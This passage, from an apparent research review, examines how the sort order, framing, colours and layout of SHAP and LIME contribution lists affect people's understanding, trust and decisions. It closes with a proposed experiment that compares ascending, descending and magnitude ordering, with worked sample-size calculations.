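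Hadash and colleagues report that participants found explanations easier to understand with positive framing, even when the prediction was unfavourable. Adding labels removed the effect of framing, although positive labels still did better than negative ones.

The terms "risk factors" and "protective factors" in Sibyl work much like these labels. Positive framing would be harder to apply there, because screeners are not simply hoping for a low score. They want to find the children who are in danger, and a high score can help them do that.

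Positive framing can also change the order of a list. Expressing the credit applicant's contributions as effects on eligibility instead of risk flips every sign, which reverses the order of a list sorted by sign but not of one sorted by magnitude. A designer who changes the framing but keeps sorting by sign therefore changes the order too, and researchers could not separate the two effects in an experiment that changed both.

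Colours can cause similar confusion. SHAP uses red for contributions that raise the prediction, which suits a risk score. But in Kaufman and colleagues' loan model, red marked the reasons for approving a loan, and some participants found this counterintuitive. ELI5 uses green for positive contributions and red for negative ones, which would be misleading for a risk score.

Green could also mislead users by implying approval. In *Designing effective explainable AI*, Maathuis, Stalenhoef and colleagues (2026) worked with people who assess business loans and car insurance claims. Some users wanted neutral indicators for values that posed no risk, so that they wouldn't assume the outcome was automatically positive. The designers therefore decided to avoid green and other colours that could have this effect.

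### How neighbouring items affect perceived importance

For a model that takes text as input, the factors are often words, and software usually shows each word's contribution by the strength of its colour, leaving the words in their original order. Researchers can therefore study whether a word's length, position or neighbours change how important it seems when the colour is the same.

Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 people 150 sentences from online reviews, with words coloured at random strengths. They asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how important one word in each sentence had been to the model. Colour had by far the strongest influence on the ratings. Ratings also increased with word length up to about eight letters, possibly because a longer word has a larger coloured area. They were higher for words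 that expressed strong feelings, which suggests that people confused what mattered to the model with what mattered to them.

A word's position in the sentence had no significant effect in this study (p = 0.79). The effect was significant when Schuff and colleagues repeated the study with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, but not in a third study with 60 participants, again in English. Word length had a significant effect in all three studies.

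The third study also tested a display that put a bar of the same width above every word instead of colouring it. The bars eliminated the effect of word length, but most of the other distortions remained. Ratings still depended on how a word's contribution ranked among the others in the sentence, which Schuff and colleagues had expected the bars to prevent. Contribution tables already use bars, so the length of a factor's name should not matter much. But readers may still judge each bar against the others on the screen. If so, shortening the list could make the remaining contributions look more or less important.

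A year later, some of the same researchers studied whether a word's colour affects how important the word next to it seems, for example whether the colour of "New" in "New York" affects how important "York" seems. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) analysed ratings from 100 people who read sentences from Wikipedia. The colours were random for 64 of these people and came from SHAP for the other 36.

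The colours of neighbouring words affected how important a word seemed, and the direction of the effect depended on how the words were related. With random colours, a strongly coloured word tended to make the word to its right seem more important if the two formed a phrase. If they did not, a strongly coloured neighbour on either side tended to make a word seem less important by contrast. With the SHAP values, neighbours also had an effect, but within phrases it came from the word on the right. Jacovi and colleagues suggest that readers compare unrelated words with each other but take in a phrase as a whole, so importance spreads from one word to the other.

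Order could affect how people read a contribution table in the same way, because sorting determines which factors are next to each other. When factors are sorted by magnitude, neighbouring contributions are usually similar in size. In the order of an application form, a small contribution may come directly after the largest, and contrast could make it look even smaller. SHAP's option to keep correlated factors together could have the opposite effect if readers treat "marital status" and "relationship" as a unit. None of these studies tested factors in a table, and neighbouring words had a small effect compared with the colour itself.

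### Effects on comprehension, trust and decisions

Among the people who saw the six displays in Kaufman and colleagues' study, those who understood the loan model better tended to trust it less (a correlation of −0.28). The reason seems to be that they noticed its bias. Each extra point of comprehension went with 0.27 extra points of perceived bias, and each point of perceived bias went with 2.35 fewer points of trust, so through this route each point of comprehension went with about 0.63 fewer points of trust. After allowing for perceived bias, comprehension had no significant effect on trust.

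These are correlations, so Kaufman and colleagues also ran an experiment in which some people saw explanations of a fairer model. Those people perceived less bias (by 0.33 standard deviations) and trusted the model more (by 0.44). It was therefore reasonable for people to trust the original model less, given what its explanations showed.

Design could also change trust in the same model. In another experiment, one version of a display removed the axes to make it simpler, and the other added ceteris-paribus plots that appeared when people pointed at a factor. With the added plots, people perceived less bias in a biased model (by 0.27 standard deviations) and trusted it slightly more (by 0.20), although comprehension hardly differed. Here too, the groups were small for effects of this size.

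Self-interest seems to have influenced trust much more than any of these changes did. People trusted the model 1.26 standard deviations more when they expected it to give them a loan, or when they agreed that it should refuse them one. However, their general attitude to the model could have affected both answers.

None of this shows whether the displays change decisions. Kaufman and colleagues asked people how much they trusted the model to approve or deny loans but did not ask them to decide any applications. Collaris and colleagues asked people to read charts but not to value a house. Someone can misread a contribution and still make the same decision. In the credit example, if the lender rejects applicants with risk scores above 60, a loan officer who mistakes high debt for the largest contribution will still see a score of 54 and accept the applicant.

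*Optimal presentation of decision explanations* reports an experiment that measured decisions as well as trust when 22 clinicians diagnosed lung disease with a conversational AI system. The format of the explanation was associated with how long the clinicians took, how much mental effort they reported, and how much they trusted the system. Highlighted text received the highest trust ratings. The experiment found no significant effect of format on diagnostic accuracy, but with so few clinicians, it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The formats also included decision trees and flowcharts, so the result may not apply to lists of contributions.

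People's opinions of a display are not a reliable guide to comprehension either. In Kaufman and colleagues' comparison, the correlation between people's perceived and actual understanding of the model was only 0.33. When Collaris and colleagues combined their two experiments, people who knew more about AI found the charts more informative but gave slightly fewer correct answers. These results are a reason to be cautious about studies that rely on ratings, including the ratings of Sibyl's contribution table.

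Preferences also vary between users. Maathuis and colleagues asked three people who worked with business loans and three who worked with insurance claims to rank five designs for showing the importance of factors. One design's three ranks added up to 8 among the loan staff and 14 among the insurance staff, where the possible totals ran from 3 to 15. The loan staff also disagreed with each other about another design, which two of them ranked fifth and the third ranked second. Six people are too few to show which design is best, and the researchers describe their work as exploratory. They also found that people who used the systems preferred short explanations, whereas compliance officers, consultants and developers often preferred more complete and technical ones.

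Their work also shows that a display can fail to meet users' needs even when they fully understand it. Seven experts rated possible requirements for explanations from 0 to 2, and they gave the highest score, 1.8, to helping people understand how to change a decision. A list of SHAP contributions does not reliably do this, for the reason most of Collaris and colleagues' participants missed. For that purpose, the choice between a contribution list and another kind of explanation may matter more than how the list is designed.

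### Whether these choices matter more than order

Kaufman and colleagues gave every display the same contributions and the same ranking of factors by importance, so that only the visual design would differ. But the displays still put the factors in different orders. LIME's bar chart and SHAP's waterfall plot put the most important factor at the top, whatever its sign, while ELI5 puts large positive contributions at the top and large negative ones at the bottom. To find the largest contribution, readers of the ELI5 table may have to compare the two ends, which could be one reason it had the lowest comprehension score of the four displays that showed contributions.

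The force plot also groups factors by sign, and one of its weaknesses in Collaris and colleagues' first experiment was in helping readers find the largest contributions. Part of the apparent effect of chart type could therefore be an effect of how the factors are arranged. Unlike the other charts, the force plot is horizontal, which may have made it less familiar. In Kaufman and colleagues' study, it scored almost as high for comprehension as the waterfall plot, perhaps because that study showed five factors, which are easier to compare than 12.

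Readers don't seem to think much about position. When Kaufman and colleagues asked which features of the display had been most useful for understanding the model, 186 people mentioned colour, 109 bars, 99 printed values and 42 position. These answers support the view that other choices matter more, but people may not notice how order affects them, as the experiment with identical cars showed.

The studies of coloured words come closest to a fair comparison, because they tested position and other visual features in the same experiment. Word length affected people's ratings in every study, while position affected them only in German. Since the colours in the first two studies were random, a word's position did not indicate its contribution. In a sorted list it does, so readers who know that the top row has the largest contribution have a good reason to pay attention to it. People also have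 to read the words of a sentence in sequence to understand it, whereas they can start anywhere in a table.

The sizes of the effects can't be compared either, because an increase of 0.68 standard deviations in comprehension is not on the same scale as a change in the number of children screeners refer for investigation. To compare labels with sort order, researchers would need to vary both in the same experiment and measure the same decisions.

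Such an experiment might also find that the two choices interact. A label such as "raises risk" lets readers understand each row on its own, so it could reduce the influence of whichever factor comes first. It could also increase that influence by making an alarming factor in the top row more memorable. If the effect of order depends on the labels, a designer can't tell which choice matters more without knowing how the rest of the list will look.

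## Whether people use the listed contributions when they decide

Re-sorting a list of contributions can change a decision only if the reader looks at the list and is influenced by it. The views in the previous three sections differ partly because they assume different readers. Someone who weighs each row against the others could show the order effects that psychologists found with cars and court cases. The order could not affect someone who reads the case, checks the score and ignores the bars. Chart type and wording would matter for that reader only if they made the list worth reading. A reader who glances only at the top two or three rows may be the most sensitive to order.

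### What explanations add to the AI's advice

On average, explanations seem to improve people's decisions very little. The meta-analysis *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 experiments from 27 articles. In all of them, people classified cases, and Haag compared the share of correct decisions between separate groups.

People who had an AI's advice with an explanation did better than people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations, but most of that gain came from the advice. They did better than people with the advice alone by only 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If scores were normally distributed, the average person with an explanation would do better than about 54% of people with the advice alone, where 50% would mean no benefit.

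Even this may be too high. Haag rated each experiment for risk of bias, meaning flaws that could distort the result, such as unclear random assignment or the exclusion of many participants. The riskier experiments reported larger gains:

| Experiments included | Gain from adding an explanation to AI advice |
|---|---|
| All | 0.09 |
| Low risk of bias | 0.05 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 |
| High risk of bias | 0.28 |
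| All except high risk of bias | 0.07 |

Neither the 0.05 gain nor the 0.07 gain was statistically significant. The gain was 0.11 for explanations that show each factor's contribution or importance, 0.07 for similar examples, and −0.02 for descriptions of what would change the prediction. These differences could easily be due to chance.

Haag did not compare sort orders, so the average could include both helpful and harmful lists. The average also measures only accuracy, not how closely people read the explanations or whether they followed the AI more often.

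### How closely people read an explanation

People often spend only a few seconds on an explanation. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked 283 people to predict whether students at a Portuguese university would graduate or drop out. For each of 15 students, participants read a table of data, such as grades and debts, and made an initial prediction. They then saw an AI's suggestion, which was right for 11 of the students, and made a final prediction. One group saw only the suggestion. The others also saw how important each factor was, shown as coloured highlighting in the table, a bar chart or text.

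In 45% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on this step. In one explanation, Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of the people who saw that explanation missed it. But they had little reason to read on, because the case was the easiest of the 15, everyone had already chosen the right answer, and the AI agreed with them. The researchers also concede that they hid the instruction too well. When the AI disagreed with participants' first choice, they took almost twice as long to make their second.

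Participants changed their minds in 43% of the cases where the AI disagreed with them. Compared with no explanation, the odds of switching were 4.9 times as high with the bar chart and 6.5 times as high with text, while highlighting had no significant effect. Odds are the probability of switching divided by the probability of not switching, so Spillner and colleagues overstate the effects when they describe people as 4.9 or 6.5 times "as likely" to switch. If 36% of people switched without an explanation, odds 4.9 times as high would mean that about 73% switched with the bar chart, or twice as many. The bar chart estimate is also very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.2 to 20.7.

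The format may not explain the whole difference. Spillner and colleagues tested highlighting and no explanation in a first round, using AI suggestions they had scripted. They tested bars and text in a second round, using a real model and SHAP values. The AI's mistakes and the importance of the factors could therefore have differed between the rounds.

These results suggest that the order of factors is most likely to matter when the reader disagrees with the AI. Such readers look at the explanation for longer and are more open to changing their decision, so the top rows are more likely to influence it. Readers who already agree will probably keep the same decision whichever factor comes first.

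Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, asked people directly what had mattered to them when deciding whether to approve loans. The researchers divided 288 participants into six groups. One group saw only the applicant's details, such as income and credit history. Another also saw the AI's prediction, its confidence in that prediction and its general accuracy. The other four groups saw all of this plus an explanation, which for one group was a chart of SHAP contributions. After eight practice cases with feedback, each participant decided eight applications and earned a small bonus for every correct decision.

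The 192 people who saw explanations ranked the applicant's details as most important, the explanation second and the information about the AI third. The order of the last two is uncertain, because it changed when Cau and Spano analysed high-confidence and low-confidence cases separately. People ranked the information about the AI above the explanation when the AI's confidence was high, and the two rankings did not differ significantly when it was low.

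The top place is also hard to interpret. A contribution chart names the applicant's details, so someone could notice a low income because of the chart and then report it as a detail of the applicant. They may not know that the chart gave them the idea.

The SHAP chart's effect on accuracy was inconclusive. The estimate favoured the chart, but the p-value of 0.035 did not meet the stricter threshold of 0.01 that Cau and Spano had set because they were testing several hypotheses. The AI's confidence had a much clearer effect. The odds that people followed its prediction were about 3.4 times as high when its confidence was high. Showing a confidence figure above the list of factors may therefore influence decisions more than reordering the list.

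People can also overestimate how much they have learned from an explanation. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) gave 40 people in supervised sessions and 107 online workers a table of 16 loan requests, shaded to show each entry's SHAP contribution. Participants rated their understanding of the model lower after a test of that understanding. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand something complicated until they have to explain it. The screeners who called Sibyl's table helpful may have had the same illusion.

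### Earlier tests of accuracy

The small average gain in the meta-analysis is consistent with several earlier experiments. *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) studied people who check a model's alerts, as a bank employee might check flagged transactions. In the first experiment, 102 students judged whether a model was right to classify each of ten people as earning more than $50,000 a year. They judged each case first without SHAP contributions and then again with them.

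The students were right 59% of the time without the contributions and 61% of the time with them. Weerts and colleagues also ran an equivalence test, which ruled out a difference of more than five percentage points. This is better evidence that any effect is small than a non-significant result alone. However, the students had already given an answer before they saw the contributions, and some may have been reluctant to change it. A second experiment with 57 people avoided this problem by showing each person each case only once. It found no significant difference in accuracy either, but with fewer people it could have missed a modest one.

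An apparent gain from an explanation may not come from its content. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, therefore included a placebo, a bar chart of random numbers. They asked 796 people to compare charts for two models that predicted Airbnb prices and choose which would be more accurate. People chose correctly 61.6% of the time with SHAP charts and 54.8% of the time with the placebo.

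The placebo groups, who saw random charts, should have chosen correctly about 50% of the time, but they scored 49.5% in one version of the task and 60.2% in the other. Dinu and colleagues suspect that people chose the model with the smaller error, which was also shown on the screen. Choosing that way would have been correct 50% of the time in the first version and 60% in the second. With SHAP, people scored about three percentage points higher than the placebo group in the first version and nine points higher in the second.

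The number of factors in the charts, which ranged from 1 to 19, had no detectable effect. We would expect this whether people used only the first few bars or none of them. The participants were choosing between models rather than deciding about a person, so they may have read the charts differently from how a loan officer would.

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2024) reported a more realistic test with three professional fraud analysts. The analysts reviewed real transactions from an online shop, most of which had risk scores too close to the middle for automatic approval or rejection. They could approve a transaction, decline it or pass it to a senior colleague. Each of the seven conditions had 500 transactions. The explanations showed the six largest contributions regardless of sign,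 with those pointing towards fraud in red and those pointing away from it in green.

Three conditions used real explanations, from LIME, TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter (another method for tree models). Two used placebos, which were either randomly chosen factors or irrelevant facts, such as the seconds in the time of purchase. In another condition, the analysts saw the transaction data without the model's score. The table compares the other six:

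| What the analysts saw besides the data | Correct decisions | Fraud caught | Transactions declined | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 82.2% | 49.3% | 17.0% | 51 seconds |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 81.9% | 38.4% | 13.7% | 67 seconds |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 80.9% | 40.5% | 15.5% | 66 seconds |
| Score and LIME | 83.2% | 38.7% | 12.2% | 58 seconds |
| Score and random factors | 82.7% | 38.7% | 13.3% | 56 seconds |
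| Score and irrelevant facts | 81.2% | 29.9% | 12.6% | 62 seconds |

Real explanations did not significantly improve any measure of the decisions, and placebo explanations did about as well. An experiment with the same analysts in 2021 had found a gain in accuracy, but fraud made up half of its transactions, compared with a more realistic 15% in the later experiment.

The analysts seem to have looked at the explanations. TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter made them significantly slower, and they were more confident with real explanations than with placebos, so they noticed a difference in content. Part of the difference in speed may be due to practice, because they saw TreeSHAP first and the placebos last.

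### Changes in what people consider

Explanations can change how people reason without making them more accurate. In their second experiment, Weerts and colleagues used a model that predicted from 13 factors whether pupils would pass mathematics, and asked participants to give reasons for each judgement. For one pupil, 2 of the 20 people without SHAP contributions mentioned absences, compared with 11 of the 29 who saw that absences had a large contribution. For another pupil, 1 of the 17 people without SHAP contributions mentioned the wish to go on to higher education, compared with 8 of the 27 who saw the contributions.

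Weerts and colleagues found changes like these for 5 of the 14 pupils they examined. Some of the changes could be due to chance, because there were few people per pupil and the researchers had searched for the words whose frequency differed most between the groups. Most of the changes involved large contributions, though, as one would expect if people paid more attention to longer bars.

*Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023) measured changes in the decisions themselves. In an online game, 607 people repeatedly chose whether to lend 10 units of money to a borrower. A lender ended up with 20 units if the borrower repaid and nothing otherwise. Participants saw ten traits of each borrower, such as patience and competitiveness, and first made ten decisions without help. They then made 20 decisions with an AI's prediction of whether the borrower would repay. Some also saw a coloured bar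 showing each trait's contribution to the prediction, calculated with LIME. Finally, everyone decided about the first ten borrowers again without help.

Bauer and colleagues estimated how strongly each trait influenced participants' choices. The LIME bars showed that competitiveness counted heavily against a borrower and patience heavily in a borrower's favour. Adding the bars increased the weight participants gave to competitiveness by 240% and to patience by 95%, and reduced the weight they gave to agreeableness by 45%. Participants had initially relied most on agreeableness, but according to LIME it hardly affected the prediction. The percentages are relative to the initial weights, so a modest change could produce a large percentage increase for a trait that people had almost ignored.

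People who saw the bars also gave the prediction 27% less weight. The explanations seem to have encouraged them to weigh the factors for themselves, which gives the sort order more chance to affect their decisions.

Some of the change lasted when participants again decided without help. Those who had seen explanations weighted the traits differently than at the start, while those who had seen only predictions gave them about the same weight as at the start. Bauer and colleagues also ran a study in which 153 property professionals estimated the prices of German apartments, some of them with SHAP explanations. They conclude from the two studies that explanations can change people's beliefs about what drives an outcome, but that people more readily accept information that fits their existing beliefs.

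Their results are the best evidence here that contributions influence readers, but they do not show that a factor's position matters. Participants may have responded to the longest bars wherever they appeared, and a reader looking for support for an existing belief could find it in any row. If position does matter, a screener who sees the same few factors at the top every day might give them more weight even in cases without a contribution table.

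### Why order could matter even if accuracy stays the same

Accuracy and reliance are different measures. Cau and Spano, for example, measured accuracy by whether each decision matched the loan's true outcome, and reliance by whether it matched the AI's prediction. A change in reliance improves accuracy only if people follow the AI more often when it is right, or less often when it is wrong.

Suppose a model recommends rejecting 100 loan applicants, of whom 50 would default and 50 would repay. A loan officer sees each applicant's contributions in either descending or ascending order, and gives the most weight to the first rows. The descending list starts with the reasons for high risk, so the officer rejects more people:

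| Result | Descending list | Ascending list |
|---|---|---|
| Would default, rejected | 35 | 25 |
| Would default, accepted | 15 | 25 |
| Would repay, rejected | 25 | 15 |
| Would repay, accepted | 25 | 35 |
| Correct decisions | 60 | 60 |
| Decisions that follow the model | 60 | 40 |

The officer makes 60 correct decisions with either list. With the descending list, the officer correctly rejects ten more people who would default but wrongly rejects ten more who would repay. The sort order changes the decisions for at least 20 applicants, but a study that measured only accuracy would find no effect.

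Measuring reliance would reveal the difference for this officer, but averaging across officers can hide it. A second officer who gave the most weight to the last rows might reject 40 applicants with the descending list and 60 with the ascending one. Together, the two officers would reject 100 applicants with each list, although the order would strongly affect each officer's decisions.

The two lists would not be equally good for the lender either, unless both kinds of mistake cost the same. Amarasinghe and colleagues assumed that approving a fraudulent purchase costs the shop three times the purchase's value, while blocking a legitimate one costs 0.8 times its value. If a lender's losses were similarly uneven, accepting ten more people who default would cost far more than rejecting ten more who would have repaid.

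Spillner and colleagues' results show that people can rely on an AI more without judging its advice better. Among participants with no experience of AI who saw text explanations, 77% switched to the AI's suggestion when it was right and 73% switched when it was wrong. Most other participants followed the AI far less often.

In the fraud experiment, analysts were almost equally accurate with the score alone (82.2%) and with TreeSHAP added (81.9%). With TreeSHAP, they caught less of the fraud (38.4%, compared with 49.3%) but wrongly declined fewer legitimate purchases. Each condition contained only about 75 fraudulent transactions, so the difference in fraud caught could be due to chance. A rough 95% confidence interval for the effect of TreeSHAP runs from 27 percentage points less fraud caught to 5 points more.

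## Experiments that rearranged a single explanation, and how to test sorting directly

The simplest test of the 2021 conjecture would show a contribution list in ascending order to some people and in descending order to others, then compare their decisions. Three searches, two of preprints and one of the wider web, found no experiment that did this or otherwise randomised the order of factors within a contribution list and measured decisions. The searches did not cover the papers that cite Zytek and colleagues, so they may have missed such a test.

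None of the closest experiments compared two ways of sorting signed contributions. Gong and colleagues measured decisions but swapped two whole explanations. The follow-up experiment on SHAP charts turned a waterfall plot upside down without comparing sort orders. Two studies from 2026 did rearrange the parts of one explanation.

### Sentences in the reader's own order

Munduku tested whether people understand an explanation better when its order matches the way they usually think about such information. The 122 participants first read descriptions of four services, such as a mobile-phone plan and a home-cleaning service, and wrote an interpretation of each. Every description contained six kinds of information, including price, access and availability. Software compared each participant's wording with the six items, estimated how prominent each item was, and averaged the results into a personal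 profile.

The software used the profile to order the sentences in later explanations. It first sorted the kinds of information by prominence, then placed side by side the two kinds that the person most often mentioned together. In the paper's example, price starts first and access last, but access moves up to second because the person tends to connect the two. This pairing step changed only 28 of the 122 orders, so prominence alone determined the other 94.

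The same people then read recommendations for a film, an exhibition, a cooking workshop and a concert. Each recommendation came with a six-sentence explanation whose wording was fixed but whose order varied. Three of the orders were based on the reader's own profile, another participant's profile, and the average profile of the other 121 participants. For the fourth, a language model received the reader's profile and the recommendation and arranged the sentences. Each person saw each order once, which gave 488 trials. After the explanation disappeared, participants said whether they would accept the recommendation, then answered one question about a fact and one that required them to combine facts.

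| Basis of the order | All questions correct | Factual questions | Combining facts | Would accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader's own profile | 86.5% | 89.3% | 83.6% | 39.3% |
| Another participant's profile | 66.0% | 72.1% | 59.8% | 41.0% |
| Average profile | 63.9% | 68.9% | 59.0% | 45.9% |
| Language model | 73.0% | 81.1% | 64.8% | 45.9% |

The main evidence for fitting the order to the reader is in the first two rows. The software used the same rule for both, so the gain of about 20 percentage points seems to come from the match between the order and the reader. Extra reading time didn't cause the gain, since the median was between 38 and 42 seconds for all four orders.

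A gain this large from moving six short sentences needs confirmation, particularly because Munduku recruited unpaid volunteers through lecture halls and social media. The questions also tested memory, because participants could no longer see the explanation, whereas a contribution table stays on the screen.

The study measured decisions only through the question about acceptance, and participants' answers had no consequences for them. Munduku found no reliable effect of order on the answers (p = 0.795), but a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference between the reader's own order and the average order runs from 19 percentage points fewer acceptances to 6 points more. The true effect could easily be large enough to matter to a lender.

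Better comprehension also doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions. Munduku cites experiments by Nava Tintarev and Judith Masthoff in which personalised explanations could increase satisfaction while making people's decisions less effective. A personal order for a child-welfare screener would start with the factors she usually considers. That could help her find them quickly, but it could also reinforce a habit of overlooking the rest. Time pressure may matter too. Munduku describes another experiment that arranged information by the importance readers had assigned to it, and the effects depended on how long they had to read.

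### Highlights revealed in sequence

Yao's (2026) master's thesis at Leiden University, *How XAI Explanation Formats Influence Human Judgment in AI-Assisted Misinformation Evaluation*, varied when people saw SHAP contributions. Seventy participants each evaluated 25 short news items (1,750 trials in total). For each item, they judged whether it was true or fake, saw one of five displays, and judged it again.

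The first display had no AI advice, and the second showed only the AI's verdict and its score. The third also coloured the item's words by their contributions, all at once. The fourth revealed the 24 words with the largest contributions, three at a time, from largest to smallest. The fifth did the same but added a warning that the model might fail on satire, ambiguous framing or unfamiliar events.

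Yao chose the items so that the AI was wrong about 10 of the 25. For those items, the thesis's counts imply that people who had initially disagreed with the AI switched to its wrong answer in 46 of 100 trials when they saw all the highlights at once, and in 31 of 87 trials (36%) with the gradual display.

The statistical support for this difference is weak. In a model that allows for differences between people and between items, the odds of switching were 0.71 times as high with the gradual display. The 95% interval runs from 0.40 to 1.27, which is compatible with anything from a 60% reduction in the odds to a 27% increase. None of the displays with AI advice led to more accurate final judgements than the display without it.

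Even a clear difference would not have shown an effect of order, because every gradual display started with the largest contributions. To test order, Yao would have needed another group that saw the smallest ones first. The gradual display also required more clicks, showed only the 24 strongest words, and took a median of 7.8 seconds instead of 4.0. Yao proposes comparing it with a static display that people have to look at for the same length of time, which would separate the effect of the sequence from the effect of the delay.

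### A direct test

A test of sorting could use loan applications, which members of the public can judge without special training. Participants would read an application, decide whether to accept it, and rate the risk of default from 0 to 100. After seeing the model's score with the contribution list, they would decide and rate again. *Influence of prior and task generated emotions on XAI explanation retention* (2025) describes a similar procedure. In that study, participants made a choice involving risk, and a system called Flobi then went through the contributions of 11 variables one by one. The researchers took a change of choice toward the system's suggestion as a sign that the participant had followed its advice.

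The software would randomly assign each participant to an ascending, descending, magnitude or side-by-side display. The cases, contributions, scores, wording and colours would be identical in every group. All the factors would have to fit on one screen so that the lists differed only in order. A plain bar chart would avoid the changing totals of a waterfall plot.

A first decision shows what each person thought before seeing the list, but it could also hide an order effect, as Gong and colleagues suspected it did in their first study. Half the participants could therefore skip the first decision, which would show whether making it weakens the effect of order.

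Whether people read the list before or after the application may also matter. In *First Impressions* (2026), an AI summary influenced people's attitudes and purchase intentions more when they read it before user reviews than after them, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position. If participants in an experiment always read the application first, the results may not apply to an office where staff open the contribution list first.

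The test also needs cases with strong evidence on both sides and cases where all the evidence points the same way. Suppose two applicants each have a baseline of 30, a score of 54 and six factors. The first has contributions of both signs, and the second has only small positive ones:

| Display | Mixed evidence | One-sided evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ascending | −18, −12, −6, +10, +20, +30 | +1, +2, +3, +4, +6, +8 |
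| Descending | +30, +20, +10, −6, −12, −18 | +8, +6, +4, +3, +2, +1 |
| Magnitude | +30, +20, −18, −12, +10, −6 | +8, +6, +4, +3, +2, +1 |
| Side by side | +30, +20, +10 beside −18, −12, −6 | All six in one column |

Because the scores are equal, the model's overall verdict can't explain a difference between the two kinds of case. The one-sided case also provides a check, because its descending and magnitude lists are identical. If the groups that see those two lists decide differently about this applicant, the cause must be chance or a habit picked up from earlier cases.

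In both examples the score is above the baseline, so the descending list begins with factors that support a high score. The test should also include mirror-image cases with scores below the baseline, where the ascending list begins with factors that support the model's low score. Otherwise, researchers could not tell whether people respond to seeing reasons for rejection first or to seeing reasons that support the model's score first.

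Researchers could use a pilot study to identify and remove factors that seem strange to participants. One participant in the Sibyl study saw a long blue bar for two parents' missing dates of birth and couldn't imagine that the missing dates were protective. A row like that would attract attention wherever it appeared, so if it often came first, its effect could look like an effect of position.

### Separating the first factor from the largest

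When factors are sorted by magnitude, the largest always comes first, so a reader who gives it the most weight may be responding to its position, the length of its bar, or both. An experiment that always uses this order cannot separate the two effects. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* recommends putting the most relevant rules first in a rule-based model, and notes that some algorithms already sort rules by strength. This is sensible for a working tool, because any extra weight that readers give to the top row goes to a factor that deserves attention.

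Comparing ascending and descending lists only partly solves the problem. In the mixed case, both lists have large contributions at the ends and small ones in the middle, so a difference in decisions would show whether the top or the bottom of the list has more influence, but not whether the top row would still have that influence if its bar were short.

A fifth group could see the rows in random order, with a new order for each case, so that position is unrelated to size. Researchers could compare the decisions of people who saw the +30 factor in the first row with those of people who saw it in the fourth. The bar would be the same length in both rows, so its size could not explain a difference. They could make the same comparison for the +10 factor. If moving either factor to the top had about the same effect, the first row would seem to give a fixed advantage to whatever is in it. If moving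 the +30 factor had a much larger effect, position would be amplifying the effect of size.

Participants in this group would have to know that the order was random, or they might assume that the first factor was the most important. The group would also need many participants, because each of the six factors would come first in only a sixth of the lists. Researchers could reduce the number of participants needed by using a few carefully chosen orders instead of all 720 possible ones.

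### How many decisions the test needs

The required sample depends mainly on the size of the effect that researchers want to detect. Suppose people reject a proportion p₁ of applicants with one list and p₂ with another. The approximate number of independent decisions needed for each list is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The value 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% significance level, and 0.84 to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. Detecting an increase from 50% to 55% requires 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.2475) / 0.0025, or about 1,560 decisions per group. An increase from 50% to 60% requires about 385, because the difference is twice as large and the formula divides by its square.

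Sibyl's screeners completed 73 case analyses. If Zytek and colleagues had divided these equally between ascending and descending lists, they would have had an 80% chance of detecting a very large effect, such as an increase from 50% to 80%, and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller. Even that assumes the 73 decisions were independent, although 13 people made them.

Repeated decisions by one person provide less evidence than the same number of decisions by different people. A strict loan officer may reject most applicants whichever list she sees, so her tenth decision partly repeats what the first nine showed. If chance put several strict officers in the descending group, their strictness could be mistaken for an effect of the order.

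Statisticians measure this similarity with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is 0 if decisions by one person are no more alike than decisions by different people, and 1 if each person always makes the same decision. If each person judges m cases with the same display, the required number of decisions increases by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten cases per person and ρ = 0.1, the factor is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, so the 1,560 decisions become about 2,960. The table shows the number of people that each group needs to detect an increase from 50% to 55%:

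| Cases per person | People per group, ρ = 0.1 | People per group, ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,560 | 1,560 |
| 10 | 297 | 578 |
| 20 | 227 | 523 |

Adding more cases per person soon helps very little. With ρ = 0.3, doubling the number of cases from 10 to 20 reduces the required size of each group by only 55 people. Each group would still need at least 468 people however many cases each person judged, because 1,560 × 0.3 = 468.

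Each person could instead see some cases in ascending order and others in descending order. Comparing each person's decisions under the two orders removes most of the problem that some officers are stricter than others. With ten cases per person and ρ = 0.1, this design would need about 280 people in total, instead of nearly 600 in two separate groups. Researchers could also estimate how much the effect varies between people, and so learn whether some favour the first rows and others the last. However, participants may notice that the order keeps changing and start to check both ends of every list, which readers with a fixed default order might not do.

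These figures apply to one comparison, but the four displays form six pairs. Testing all six with the usual correction for multiple tests would require about 2,400 independent decisions per group. Researchers would need fewer if they chose ascending versus descending order as the main comparison in advance and treated the others as exploratory.

### What each view predicts

People who expect order to change decisions would predict a difference between ascending and descending lists in the mixed cases, but its direction depends on the mechanism. If attention falls from one row to the next, the descending list should produce more rejections. For example, with each row getting 90% of the weight of the row above it, the mixed contributions add up to about +33 in descending order and +4 in ascending order, compared with +21 and +17 for the one-sided contributions. Under this mechanism, order should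 therefore make a large difference in the mixed cases and a small one in the same direction in the one-sided cases.

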